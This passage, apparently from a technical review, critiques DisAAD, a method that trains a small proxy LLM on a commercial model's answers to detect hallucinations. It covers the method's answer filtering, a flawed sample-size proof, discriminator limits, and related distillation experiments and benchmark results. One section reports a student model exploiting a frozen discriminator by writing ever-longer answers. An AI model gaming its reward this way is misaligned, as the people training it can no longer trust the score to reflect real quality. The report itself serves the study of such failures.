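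Temperature changes the split before any selection. A model sampling at temperature $T$ raises each token's probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results. At a temperature of 0.6, a 60/40 choice between two tokens becomes 66/34, and at 1.5 it becomes 57/43. Cui and colleagues specify only that the temperature is above 0.5, so the direction of this effect is unknown.

They narrow the answers on purpose, because they want the proxy to learn the target's "high-probability regions", and they describe LLM outputs as having a long tail. Some of that tail is surely noise from high-temperature sampling, and leaving it out is reasonable if the aim is to imitate the target's usual replies. But when the target confabulates, its uncertainty also shows up in the tail, as the occasional answer that states a different fact.

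### Which questions and answers drop out

The length rule is poorly suited to the questions, because the paper's prompt templates tell the target to answer concisely, yet the filter's example of a minimum length is 15 words. The prompt that Cui and colleagues give their automatic judge includes an example of a right answer and a wrong one. The right answer, "M. Venkaiah Naidu", is the three-word name of an Indian vice president. The wrong answer is a 17-word sentence that attributes a song to the wrong band. A 15-word minimum would drop the right answer and keep the wrong one.

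The filter also removes the shortest admissions of ignorance, such as "I don't know", though it would keep refusals that run to a paragraph. These short admissions are some of the clearest evidence that the target lacks knowledge. A proxy trained without them will tend to predict an answer where the target might have declined to answer.

Filtering also removes whole prompts, because each needs nine valid high-temperature answers out of 14. If each answer independently has an 80% chance of passing the filter, the prompt is kept 96% of the time. At 50%, it is kept only 21% of the time. The distillation set therefore over-represents questions that the target answers at length. A pharmacy's set, for example, could contain many explanations of side effects and few plain doses.

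Theory doesn't predict how prompts missing from the training set will affect the score. On a topic without training examples, the proxy mostly keeps the uncertainty it had before distillation. A small model that never learned a drug's dose may be uncertain about a correct answer and cause a false alarm, or it may favor the same wrong dose as the target and miss the error.

### The sample-size theorem

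Cui and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why so few answers are enough, and in their "Limitations" section they cite their theoretical analysis as support for training on a small set. The theorem measures error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For one prompt, let $P(y)$ be the probability that the target gives answer $y$, and let $\hat P(y)$ be an estimate of it. Then

$$D_{KL}(P\parallel\hat P)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{\hat P(y)}$$

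which is zero if the two distributions agree and grows as $\hat P$ assigns too little probability to answers the target does give. According to the theorem, if $\hat P$ comes from counting $k$ samples, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_{KL}(P\parallel\hat P)\le\frac{C_1}{k^{\gamma}}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{k}}$$

for some constants $C_1$, $C_2$ and $\gamma>0$.

Even if the theorem were correct, it would cover very little of the method. $\hat P$ is a table of counts for a single prompt. The theorem's title refers to adversarial distillation, but the theorem doesn't include the proxy, its add-on weights, either loss or the discriminator. The relevant $k$ is about ten, the number of answers kept per prompt, not the 1,000 in the whole set. With $k=10$ and $\delta=0.05$, the square root is 0.55, and it is multiplied by a constant of unknown size.

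Another theorem in the same appendix states that the proxy is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in the input can change the output only by a limited multiple of that amount. The proof treats the proxy as one matrix multiplication, which ignores the attention and nonlinear steps of a real LLM. Even a smooth proxy could be wrong on unseen prompts, because the theorem doesn't compare it with the target. And a small edit to the text, such as changing one drug name in a dosing question, can change the correct answer completely.

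The sample-size theorem also requires independent draws from $P$, but DisAAD mixes temperatures and then selects answers by similarity. More sampling doesn't fix this, because the estimate would converge to the wrong distribution. If the developers collected 15,000 answers in the proportions 9:4:2 and kept the nearest 10,000, they would still have 9,000 weekly and 1,000 daily answers.

#### Where the proof fails

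The first failure occurs when the sample misses an answer that the target can give. The counts then assign that answer zero probability, and the KL divergence is infinite. Mourtada (2025) points this out in *Estimation of discrete distributions in relative entropy* and describes raw counts as prone to underestimating uncertainty. Suppose the target prescribes the daily dose 5% of the time and the weekly dose otherwise. There is a 60% chance that ten independent answers are all weekly, which makes the divergence infinite. The problem is worse under the paper's own assumption that the probabilities of an LLM's answers follow a power law, with the $i$-th most likely answer having a probability proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. If there are infinitely many possible answers, every finite sample misses some of them, so the left side of the theorem is infinite for every $k$.

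Cui and colleagues notice the zero and mention smoothing the counts as the standard remedy. They don't choose a smoothing rule, although their next bound depends on one. That bound limits the contribution of answers absent from the $k$ samples to $-\ln(1-U_k)$, where the missing mass $U_k$ is the total probability of those answers. If the missing mass is 0.1, the limit is 0.105. Suppose all of that mass belongs to one answer, but the smoothing rule spreads a probability of 0.1 evenly over 1,000 possible unseen answers. The contribution is then $0.1\ln(0.1/0.0001)=0.69$, more than six times the limit. Choosing a rule that reliably meets the limit would require knowing roughly how the target distributes its probability among unseen answers.

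The next error is in the bound on how far the missing mass $U_k$ can stray from its average. The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such deviations, on the incorrect assumption that changing one sample changes $U_k$ by at most $1/k$. Suppose the target answers "weekly" 60% of the time and "daily" 40%, and all ten samples are "weekly". The missing mass is 0.4. Replacing one sample with "daily" reduces it to zero, a change of 0.4, when the assumed maximum is 0.1.

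The proof also requires the relative errors of the observed frequencies to have a small sum. If a text with a probability of 0.001 appears once among ten samples, its observed frequency is 0.1 and its relative error, $|0.1-0.001|/0.001$, is 99. Long answers sampled at high temperature seldom repeat word for word, so most of the ten samples would probably be low-probability texts like this one.

Cui and colleagues also make a smaller error about the rate. They write that for a typical LLM the expected missing mass shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{k}$ and therefore dominates for large $k$. At that rate, the $1/\sqrt{k}$ term would dominate because it shrinks more slowly. The error matters little because the final bound contains a square root anyway. However, the missing mass shrinks that fast only if $\alpha$ is above 2, and they cite no measurement of $\alpha$ for any LLM. With $\alpha=1.1$, their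 formula gives a rate of about $k^{-0.09}$. Going from ten samples to 1,000 would then reduce the missing-mass term only from 0.81 to 0.53, before multiplying by the constant.

#### What can be rescued

The missing mass measures how representative a dataset is, provided that the data come from the true distribution (*Novel Bernstein-like Concentration Inequalities for the Missing Mass*, 2015). Berend and Kontorovich report in *On the Concentration of the Missing Mass* (2012) that McAllester and Ortiz showed in 2003 that Hoeffding's inequality and related standard inequalities are inadequate for exponential bounds of the right order on the missing mass. Yari Saeed Khanloo argues, however, in *Novel Deviation Bounds for Mixture of Independent Bernoulli Variables* (2014) that standard inequalities can work for the missing mass but may give weak results.

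A valid replacement exists. For independent draws, Berend and Kontorovich give a simpler proof of McAllester and Ortiz's bound

$$\Pr\left(U_n>\mathbb{E}[U_n]+\varepsilon\right)\le e^{-n\varepsilon^2}$$

This is the side that matters for misses, since the danger is that the sample overlooks more than expected. (For the other side, they improve the constant in the exponent from about 1.36 to 1.92.) With this bound, the margin in Cui and colleagues' proof has to grow by a factor of $\sqrt 2$, which is a small change to the formula. But at 95% confidence, the margin for ten draws is 0.55, so the bound can't exclude a missing mass of more than half the target's answers. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 1,200 independent draws for each prompt.

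Smoothing solves the problem of infinite divergence. The oldest rule, due to Laplace, adds one to the count of each possible answer. With $n$ independent draws and $d$ possible answers, Mourtada gives the bound

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{KL}(P\parallel\hat P)\right]\le\ln\left(1+\frac{d-1}{n+1}\right)$$

For ten draws and three possible meanings, this bound is 0.17, which is a useful guarantee. For ten draws and 1,000 possible texts, it is 4.5, while giving every text the same probability guarantees at most 6.9. Both bounds apply to the average over repeated samples. Mourtada's bound for a single sample at a chosen confidence level requires at least 12 draws and has a constant of 110,000, so it doesn't help with ten answers.

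The theorem can therefore still apply to one prompt with a few possible meanings, if the developers keep every independent draw and smooth the counts explicitly. Ten answers then give a rough estimate of the target's uncertainty. If the target's true probabilities for three meanings were 60%, 27% and 13%, the raw counts from ten independent draws would understate the entropy by about 0.1 nats on average. Selecting answers lowered it by 0.6 nats in the earlier example, so the choice of which answers to keep could do far more harm than having only ten.

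A neural network does some smoothing, because softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The KL divergence from target to proxy is therefore finite, but its size depends on how much probability the proxy leaves for answers it hasn't seen, which comes from Llama's original training. One of Mourtada's proofs shows why no estimator can avoid this guesswork. He compares a source that always gives the same answer with one that occasionally gives another. If only the first answer appears in the sample, the two sources are indistinguishable, and no estimate can be right for both. In the pharmacy's case, ten answers of "weekly" in a row could come from a target that never errs, but a target that gives the daily dose 26% of the time would also produce them once in 20 attempts.

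### What a perfect discriminator would detect

For one prompt, let $P(y)$ now be the frequency of answer $y$ among the target answers shown to the discriminator, and $Q(y)$ its frequency among the proxy's. If the discriminator outputs the value $D$ for that answer, the answer adds

$$-P(y)\ln D-Q(y)\ln(1-D)$$

to its loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives $P(y)/D=Q(y)/(1-D)$, and so

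$$D^*(y)=\frac{P(y)}{P(y)+Q(y)}$$

This result comes from *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced training against a discriminator. An answer that makes up 60% of the target's replies and 20% of the proxy's gets a score of 0.75. If the two distributions match, every answer gets 0.5. The same paper proves that the generator, which in DisAAD is the proxy, reaches its best possible value only when the two distributions match exactly.

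DisAAD's training ends with a prediction gap of about 0.005, which can occur even when the proxy never gives an answer that the target gives 1% of the time. Suppose the proxy otherwise reproduces the target's proportions. A perfect discriminator assigns 1 to the missing answer and $0.99/1.99=0.4975$ to every other answer. Its average is $0.01\times 1+0.99\times 0.4975=0.5025$ on the target's answers and 0.4975 on the proxy's, a gap of 0.005. In general, a proxy that omits a share $m$ of the target's answers in this way produces a gap of $m/(2-m)$, which is about half of $m$ when $m$ is small.

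A gap of 0.005 can also occur when the proxy gives an answer too rarely. If the target prescribes the daily dose 3% of the time and the proxy 1% of the time, the perfect discriminator's gap is again 0.005, although the proxy gives the dangerous answer only a third as often. When both models give an answer about half the time, the same gap corresponds to a difference of about seven percentage points, such as 53.5% for the target and 46.5% for the proxy.

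The gap is an average over prompts. An error of this size would be tolerable on a single question, but the average can be small even when the error on one prompt is large. If the proxy matched the target perfectly on 199 prompts and shared no answers with it on the 200th, which might be the only one about methotrexate, the gap would still be 0.005.

The filter creates a more serious problem, because the discriminator compares the proxy with only the selected answers, not the ones the developers discarded. In the earlier example, the target's real shares were 60% weekly, 27% daily and 13% every other day, while the selected answers split 90%, 10% and 0%. A hallucination detector needs a proxy that reproduces the real shares. If the proxy does so exactly, a perfect discriminator scores its weekly answers 0.6, its daily answers 0.27 and its every-other-day answers 0. The penalties for the first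 two are 0.51 and 1.30, and the penalty for the third has no upper limit. The prediction gap is 0.13, about 27 times the value at which DisAAD's training settles. If the discriminator influences the proxy as intended, the selected data will therefore cause even a perfect discriminator to push a proxy with the right amount of uncertainty towards too little.

### What a weaker discriminator can hide

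A small gap can also mean that the discriminator is poor. If it outputs 0.5 for everything, the gap is zero whatever the proxy has learned.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) analyses how much a limited discriminator can miss when a generator is trained against it. The paper defines a "neural net distance", the largest difference that any network in a given class can find between two distributions. This distance can be close to zero even when the distributions are far apart. A discriminator with $p$ parameters finds a difference of at most $\varepsilon$ between a varied distribution and a generator that only repeats a fixed set of samples from it, if the set has at least roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ members. More training examples don't help the discriminator, because it has too few parameters to detect the difference.

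For a network with a million trainable parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.005, $p/\varepsilon^2$ is 40 billion samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. A proxy limited to 40 billion answers would still be varied enough for a pharmacy's questions, so the theorem doesn't imply that DisAAD's proxy will collapse to one answer per question. It does mean that the distributions can differ even when the gap is small. Even GPT-2 has ample capacity to distinguish "day" from "week", but whether the discriminator uses its capacity on the words that matter depends on its training.

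Experiments with images support the link to capacity. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017), Arora and Zhang trained image generators against discriminators of eight sizes and kept the other settings fixed. The variety of the generated images grew almost in proportion to discriminator size and then levelled off. They call this a crude first test and suggest that variety may have levelled off because other settings would also have to change. By contrast, *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (2018) argues that a discriminator designed for a specific family of generators can in principle reduce the loss of variety, though nobody has shown that a partly frozen GPT-2 is such a design for Llama.

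DisAAD's discriminator can also tell the two models' answers apart by features that are easier to learn than facts, such as length. The developers filter the target's answers for length and repetition, but the printed algorithm passes the proxy's answers to the discriminator unfiltered. Suppose that 30% of the proxy's early answers are shorter than the filter's minimum length and none of the target's are, except perhaps the default reply, since the rule covers only high-temperature answers. A discriminator that only counts words would then achieve a gap of at least 0.18. The proxy could close this gap by writing longer answers, and the curve would fall towards zero just as it would if the proxy were learning the target's uncertainty. The discriminator could use headings, greetings and stock phrases in the same way.

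Even a capable discriminator measures something narrower than uncertainty. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove that the ideal score for an answer in this kind of distillation is $\log(P(y)/Q(y))$ plus a constant for each prompt, where $P$ is the teacher's distribution and $Q$ is the distribution of the student answers the discriminator trains on. In their example, a student can give a correct answer, a hallucination or an unhelpful refusal. If an update shifts the student from hallucinations to refusals, the discriminator's training data no longer include hallucinations, although the student may produce them again later. Their remedy is to mix comparisons from earlier in training into each batch.

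The remedy reduced the number of times the discriminator's accuracy dipped below chance from six to one. Such dips complicate DisAAD's stopping rule, because one low reading could mean either that the proxy has converged or that the discriminator has temporarily failed to adapt to the proxy's changes. Cui and colleagues report that the gap stabilises, which makes a momentary dip less likely, but a discriminator that relies on superficial cues would also produce a stable gap.

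### The direction of each fault

The table below gives the expected effect of each fault on the uncertainty score when the total evidence in the logits stays the same. A lower score on a false answer causes a miss only if the score falls below the threshold, and lower scores on correct answers reduce false alarms. "Open" means theory alone doesn't determine the direction of the effect.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Likely result |
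|---|---|---|
| Selection keeps answers close to a default reply with the most common meaning | Lower | Misses |
| Selection keeps answers close to a default reply with a minority meaning | Open | Either |
| The filter removes short admissions of ignorance | Lower | Misses |
| The filter removes questions with short answers | Open | Either |
| Ten answers fail to include one that the target gives occasionally | Usually lower | Misses |
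| The target gives the same false answer every time | Lower | Misses |
| The sampling temperature differs from the one the hospital uses | Lower if the sampling temperature is below the hospital's, higher if above | Misses or false alarms, respectively |
| The discriminator learns from selected answers | Usually lower | Misses |
| The discriminator overlooks answers that the proxy has dropped | Stays too low | Misses |
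| The discriminator judges by length or format | Open | Either |
| The overall level of the proxy's logits drifts, so total evidence changes | Open | Either |

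## Experiments on what distillation does to a model's uncertainty

According to the calculations above, most faults in the training answers or the discriminator make the proxy's score too low. Several recent experiments measure some of these effects, although none of them uses DisAAD. In this literature, the pharmacy's commercial LLM would be called the teacher, and the proxy that imitates it would be called the student.

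### Students trained on a few answers

The closest measurements are in Cui and Pei's *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026). They distinguish how much one student's answers to the same question vary from how much separately trained students disagree. Ideally, a student's answers would vary as much as the teacher's, and separately trained students would agree.

Cui and Pei used GPT-2 as the teacher and fine-tuned it on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with expert answers. The ten students started as DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2, and learned from one teacher answer per question. Cui and Pei then sampled 1,000 answers from each model and compared their embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning. The students' answers covered a noticeably narrower range than the teacher's.

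They also prove that a typical student has no more entropy than its teacher, but the proof assumes that the students' pooled answers have no more entropy than the teacher's. Pooled answers always have at least as much entropy as the average student, so the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The main evidence is their check of the assumption, which uses the variance of embeddings as a stand-in for entropy. The assumption held on at least 99.96% of prompts at six teacher temperatures.

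Cui and Pei attribute the narrowing to training on a single answer per prompt, which shows the student only one of the answers the teacher might have given. That is probably not the whole explanation. If a student sees one answer to each of 100 similar dosing questions, and 60 of the answers are weekly and 40 are daily, it still minimises its loss over the group by predicting a 60/40 split. The split disappears only once the student memorises the answer to each question. DisAAD trains its proxy on ten answers per prompt, which gives it some protection against narrowing, to the extent that the selection step leaves disagreement among them.

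A student that is too narrow could still rank questions well if its spread rose and fell with the teacher's. To test this, Cui and Pei sampled ten answers per question from each model and measured the average distance between them. They calculated R², the share of the variation in the student's spread explained by a straight-line fit to the teacher's spread. The last column below shows the square root of R², which is the correlation between the two spreads.

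| What the student learned from | R² | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher answer per question | 0.071 | 0.27 |
| Three teacher answers per question | 0.109 | 0.33 |
| Five teacher answers per question | 0.138 | 0.37 |
| Expert answers, no teacher | 0.151 | 0.39 |

R² nearly doubles when the number of answers per prompt rises from one to five, which supports collecting several. But the student in the last row was never trained on the teacher's answers, and its spread matched the teacher's slightly better than any other student's did. This is probably because both models had learned from the same expert answers and so were uncertain about the same questions. Cui and Pei's best correction, which weights teacher and student estimates by their variances, raised R² to only 0.152.

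The same questions can be hard for two models even if neither learned from the other, so a correlation between a proxy's uncertainty and its target's is weak evidence that distillation transferred anything. The equivalent control for DisAAD is the base proxy, which is the same Llama model before it is trained on the target's answers.

The match also got worse as the teacher became more random. With one answer per question, R² fell from 0.095 at a teacher temperature of 0.5 to 0.056 at 2.0. Cui and Pei also say that more answers per question reduce hallucination, but their only evidence is that the average cosine similarity to the expert answers rose from 0.319 to 0.353, which doesn't show that the answers were factually correct.

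### Results that point the other way

In another of Cui and Pei's tests, twenty students began with identical weights and learned from the same set of teacher answers. At every teacher temperature, the students' sampled answers varied slightly more than the teacher's. Cui and Pei call the difference negligible and say it doesn't contradict their theorem because the training answers were fixed. But any single distillation run, including DisAAD's, uses a fixed set of answers. The two results are hard to reconcile, so the narrowing is not firmly established even for these models.

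Cui and Pei also report that simple classifiers (logistic regressions and small neural networks) largely preserved the teacher's entropy. The classifiers learned from the teacher's top choice for each example, much as a proxy would if it trained only on default replies. Cui and Pei treated two mean entropies as equivalent if the ranges within one standard deviation of each mean overlapped. This criterion is far too lenient because the standard deviation measures how much individual examples vary, not how precisely the mean is known.

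Their largest discrepancy is on Covertype, where a model predicts the type of forest from map data. These are the results for logistic regression on 10,000 test examples:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.75% | 71.69% |
| Mean entropy when the model is right | 0.769 | 0.376 |
| Mean entropy when the model is wrong | 0.881 | 0.489 |

The student is as accurate as the teacher, but its overall mean uncertainty is about half as high, at 0.408 compared with 0.800. The difference is more than 100 standard errors if the two sets of scores are treated as independent. The student's uncertainty is lower even on its wrong answers than the teacher's is on its correct ones.

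The ranking degrades much less. The scores of wrong and right answers differ by about 0.11 for both models. If the scores in each group followed a bell curve, the AUROC would fall only from 0.66 to 0.61. But a threshold of 0.8 would flag about 67% of the teacher's errors and only 14% of the student's.

Training on top choices can reduce a classifier's entropy a great deal, but it doesn't always do so. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, entropy fell from 0.233 to 0.094 for logistic regression but rose from 0.027 to 0.035 for the small neural network. On the smaller Digits set, both kinds of model stayed close to their teachers' entropy.

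The language models in these experiments are small and old. DistilGPT2 has about 82 million parameters, less than a tenth of DisAAD's smallest proxy. A larger student has more capacity to copy the teacher's spread, but it can also memorise individual answers more easily. DistilGPT2's makers trained it to imitate GPT-2. GPT-4 and Llama have no such relationship, so their uncertainties might match even less well.

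When Cui and Pei added small random changes to DistilGPT2's weights before training, the students differed more from the teacher and from one another. DisAAD starts from Llama's published weights, which removes this source of variation until its developers switch to a new base model.

### Inherited overconfidence

A student can also copy its teacher's uncertainty accurately and still be wrong, if the teacher is overconfident. Brown and Russell (2026) show this in *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes*, using algebra problems with five possible answers. Their teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and their student was DeBERTa, a classifier with 86 million parameters. One version of the student learned from the teacher's output probabilities. Another learned from a probe, a small network trained to predict the right answer from the teacher's hidden states.

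| Model | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 74.5% | 44.7% | 29.8 |
| Student of the teacher's outputs | 48% | 26.6% | 21.4 |
| Probe on the teacher's hidden states | 52% | 50.3% | 1.7 |
| Student of the probe | 35.5% | 29.4% | 6.1 |

The two students share an architecture and training data but differ in what they imitated, so the first student's extra overconfidence must come largely from the teacher's outputs. Giving the true answers 30% of the weight in the training loss didn't correct the overconfidence.

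The experiment differs from DisAAD. The students score barely above the 20% expected from guessing, and they were trained on probabilities that a closed target doesn't return. But sampled text can pass on the same overconfidence, because the proxy learns to assign a wrong dose a probability that matches how often it appears in the distillation set.

In this experiment, the teacher's hidden states gave a better-calibrated signal than its outputs. Brown and Russell acknowledge that their method can't be used with models available only through an interface, so a pharmacy's proxy for such a model has to learn from the outputs.

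Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust the Uncertain Teacher* that overconfident teachers are a general problem in distillation, and that rescaling probabilities afterwards can't restore distinctions missing from the teacher's output. They retrain the teacher to be less certain on difficult examples, then move some of its probability from a wrong top choice to the right answer. With their settings, the second step would change probabilities of 70% for a daily dose and 30% for the correct weekly one to 42% and 58%. The hospital could do neither step, because it can't retrain a commercial LLM or see its probabilities. The second step also requires the correct answer to every training question.

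All these results concern probabilities or sampled text, whereas DisAAD's score depends on the raw size of the logits. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that distillation can affect logit size too. Chen and colleagues measured the kurtosis of the values in the final hidden layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, from which the model computes its logits. Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme values dominate. It rose from 88 to 249 after ordinary distillation and was 73 after adversarial distillation. Chen and colleagues did not measure the logits themselves, and DisAAD should cause a smaller change because it trains add-on weights on 1,000 answers.

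### When a student exploits the discriminator

The best evidence on discriminators comes from generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a method from Ye and colleagues at Microsoft that uses a discriminator as a reward model. They collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to about 200,000 prompts and trained students of 3 to 14 billion parameters. In the first epoch (one pass through the data), the student learned from the teacher's answers in the ordinary way, while the discriminator learned to score those answers above the student's. In the next two epochs, the student generated eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with higher discriminator scores more probable.

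Ye and colleagues measured the quality of the student's answers, not its uncertainty. GPT-4o scored each answer against a reference, and a score of 50 meant the two were equally good. So these experiments can show how adversarial training breaks down, but not how far a breakdown would shift a hallucination score. They also used about 2,000 times as many prompts as DisAAD, so a failure that took hundreds of steps to develop might not have time to appear in DisAAD's short training.

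One experiment comes close to testing a biased discriminator. Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fixed version of the student, then froze the discriminator and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student had learned to exploit it and was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while GPT-5-Chat's answers averaged 329. The discriminator's training had not included such answers, so it had not learned to give them low scores. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training remained stable for thousands of steps.

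Even then, the answers got longer. The 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens on the main test set, compared with 345 before distillation and 320 after ordinary distillation. All five students wrote longer answers on that test set than the teacher or their own earlier versions. Ye and colleagues also chose which saved version of each student to use partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so the discriminator was not the only safeguard. If a discriminator as large as the student leaves a 26% difference in something as obvious as length, a smaller one could leave subtler differences in uncertainty.

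DisAAD does update its discriminator, so it avoids the frozen design. But several of its other choices did poorly in GAD's tests:

| GAD variant | Student size | Score | Ordinary distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 7B | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| No separate warm-up for the student | 7B | 49.7 | 49.2 |
| No warm-up for the discriminator | 7B | 49.0 | 49.2 |
| Discriminator twice the student's size | 7B | 50.5 | 49.2 |
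| Standard method | 3B | 48.9 | 47.5 |
| Cross-entropy loss for the discriminator | 3B | 47.9 | 47.5 |
| Discriminator over twice the student's size | 3B | 47.8 | 47.5 |

Without a warm-up, the discriminator initially lagged behind the student and gave it little useful feedback, so the result was slightly worse than with no discriminator. The cross-entropy row is the most relevant to DisAAD, whose discriminator uses that kind of loss. GAD's standard loss directly compares the two models' answers to the same prompt, and replacing it with cross-entropy removed most of the benefit over ordinary distillation. The differences are small and come from an automatic judge, so the exact order is less reliable than the general pattern.

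Ye and colleagues found that a discriminator of the student's own size worked best, but they compared it only with larger ones. If DisAAD's discriminator is GPT-2, it is much smaller than the proxy, a case they did not test. Chen and colleagues, who propose a rival to GAD, describe the balance between student and discriminator as fragile, because feedback becomes uninformative if the discriminator is too weak and the training signal fades if it is too strong. Their method has no discriminator and instead trains the student to prefer the teacher's answers to the ones the student wrote before training. It took about 4 hours instead of 40 and matched or beat GAD's published scores in 15 of 16 comparisons, so adversarial training seems unnecessary, at least for answer quality.

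### Why adversarial training can narrow the answers

A discriminator that works properly can still make a student too certain. Ye and colleagues showed this with a toy teacher whose outputs, the numbers 0 to 9, clustered around several values. The student could form only one cluster. It spread its probability over all the teacher's clusters under ordinary distillation, but concentrated on values it could reproduce well under adversarial training.

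The difference follows from what each method minimises. Ordinary distillation minimises $D_{KL}(P\parallel Q)$, where $P$ is the teacher's distribution and $Q$ the student's. This is large if the student neglects anything the teacher often writes. With the ideal discriminator score for GAD, $\ln(P/Q)$ plus a constant for each prompt, the student's average reward is, apart from that constant,

$$\sum_y Q(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}=-D_{KL}(Q\parallel P)$$

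Training therefore reduces the divergence in the opposite direction, which is large if the student writes things the teacher rarely does. This divergence penalises the student much less for leaving out things the teacher would write.

Suppose a target recommends 7.5 mg in 49.5% of its answers, 15 mg in another 49.5%, and 10 mg in the remaining 1%. Its entropy is 0.74 nats. Suppose also that a limited proxy can only give all three doses equal probability or put 98% on 7.5 mg and 1% on each of the others.

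| Proxy | $D_{KL}(P\parallel Q)$ | $D_{KL}(Q\parallel P)$ | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 0.36 | 0.91 | 1.10 |
| 98% on 7.5 mg | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.11 |

Ordinary distillation favors a proxy that overestimates the target's uncertainty, which would tend to cause false alarms. Adversarial training favors one that almost eliminates that uncertainty, which would tend to cause missed hallucinations.

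A real proxy is less limited than this. Llama can give 49.5% to each of two tokens, and if a student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences reach zero at the same point. The preference matters when the proxy can't match the target on every prompt, which is likely for a small model trained on 1,000 answers. DisAAD also keeps the ordinary loss throughout training, whereas GAD drops it after the first epoch. Keeping it should counteract the narrowing, but how much depends on the undisclosed weight $\lambda$.

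### What a near-zero prediction gap suggests

Ma and colleagues at Meta (who developed the persistent-negatives method, not the logit score) repeated GAD with 192,014 GPT-5 Chat answers. In their version, half of each discriminator batch is drawn from a pool of 4,096 comparisons from recent training steps. This made dips below chance rarer and raised the discriminator's lowest accuracy over 748 updates from 41% to 46%. Both results come from a single run, and the student was changing along with the discriminator, so they don't show that the discriminator itself improved.

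Changing the comparisons also changed which answers the discriminators rewarded. The researchers had the final discriminators from both methods score the same sets of eight answers to 128 new prompts, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.80. The discriminators mostly but not entirely agreed, even though they had learned from the same teacher. A discriminator's preferences therefore depend partly on which student answers its developers show it.

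The discriminators' average accuracy is more revealing for DisAAD. In standard GAD it was 89%, so the discriminator could usually tell the teacher's answer from the student's. That is possible only if the two models' answers differ a good deal. Let $TV$ be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities. No discriminator can then pick the teacher's answer from a pair more often than

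$$\frac{1}{2}+TV-\frac{TV^2}{2}$$

An accuracy of 89.4% requires a $TV$ of at least 0.54. An ideal discriminator of the kind DisAAD uses would then have a prediction gap of at least $TV^2$, or 0.29. The gap reported for DisAAD is about 0.005, nearly 60 times smaller than that minimum.

The comparison is rough because the models and prompts differ and 89% is an average over training. But DisAAD used about 0.5% as many answers, so its proxy is unlikely to have become a far better copy. More plausibly, its discriminator is too weak to detect the remaining differences, or the proxy has memorised typical answers to its 100 prompts. In either case, the small gap would not mean that the proxy shares the target's uncertainty about a new question.

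### Copying style without knowledge

A student can also resemble its teacher in ways unrelated to what the teacher knows. Ye and colleagues counted the short word sequences that students shared with GPT-5-Chat. The 14-billion-parameter student trained by ordinary distillation shared more of them than the adversarially trained student, but received a lower score from GPT-4o. They conclude that ordinary distillation tends to memorise the teacher's wording, while adversarial training better captures its overall style. A hallucination detector needs a proxy that reproduces the target's uncertainty, and a proxy could learn how the target phrases a dosing recommendation without learning which doses the target is unsure of.

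The quality scores don't show how much knowledge the students acquired. The judge was told to give one rating that combines helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, so a longer and more polished answer can score well despite an error. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student scored 52.1 and its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, though the student is unlikely to have known more.

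Ordinary distillation also helped little outside its training domain, even with 200,000 prompts. It raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score on new prompts from the training source but lowered it from 47.6 to 47.2 on Dolly, a separate set of instructions. GAD raised the Dolly score to 48.5. If answer quality transfers this unevenly, a proxy trained on 50 drug questions may have learned little about how the target handles the thousands of others that pharmacists could ask.

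## Benchmark tests: whose uncertainty the proxy measures

In most of the tests that Cui and colleagues report, DisAAD's proxy separates the target's right answers from its wrong ones better than rival detectors do. This may be because the proxy has learned where the target is unsure, or just because the same questions are hard for both models.

The distinction matters to a pharmacy because a proxy that tracks the target's uncertainty can flag gaps specific to the target. If the proxy measures only its own uncertainty, its warnings help only to the extent that both models perform poorly on the same drugs.

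### DisAAD's scores

The tests use TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and biomedical questions from BioASQ. Two of the three targets, LLaMA2-70B and Qwen3-32B, are open models, so the researchers could also compute scores from the targets' own logits. The third is GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The table gives AUROCs.

| Target | Benchmark | DisAAD | Best rival that needs only text | Logit score from the target's own logits |
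|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | TruthfulQA | 0.802 | 0.662 | 0.722 |
| LLaMA2-70B | BioASQ | 0.705 | 0.599 | 0.590 |
| LLaMA2-70B | TriviaQA | 0.650 | 0.658 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 0.748 | not tested | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | 0.657 | not tested | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.694 | not tested | 0.752 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 0.808 | 0.661 | unavailable |
| GPT-4 | BioASQ | 0.699 | 0.658 | unavailable |
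| GPT-4 | TriviaQA | 0.689 | 0.576 | unavailable |

DisAAD does worse than another method in two cases, both on TriviaQA. On LLaMA2-70B, semantic entropy does slightly better, by less than the spread reported with each result. On Qwen3-32B, the target's own logits do better by almost six points.

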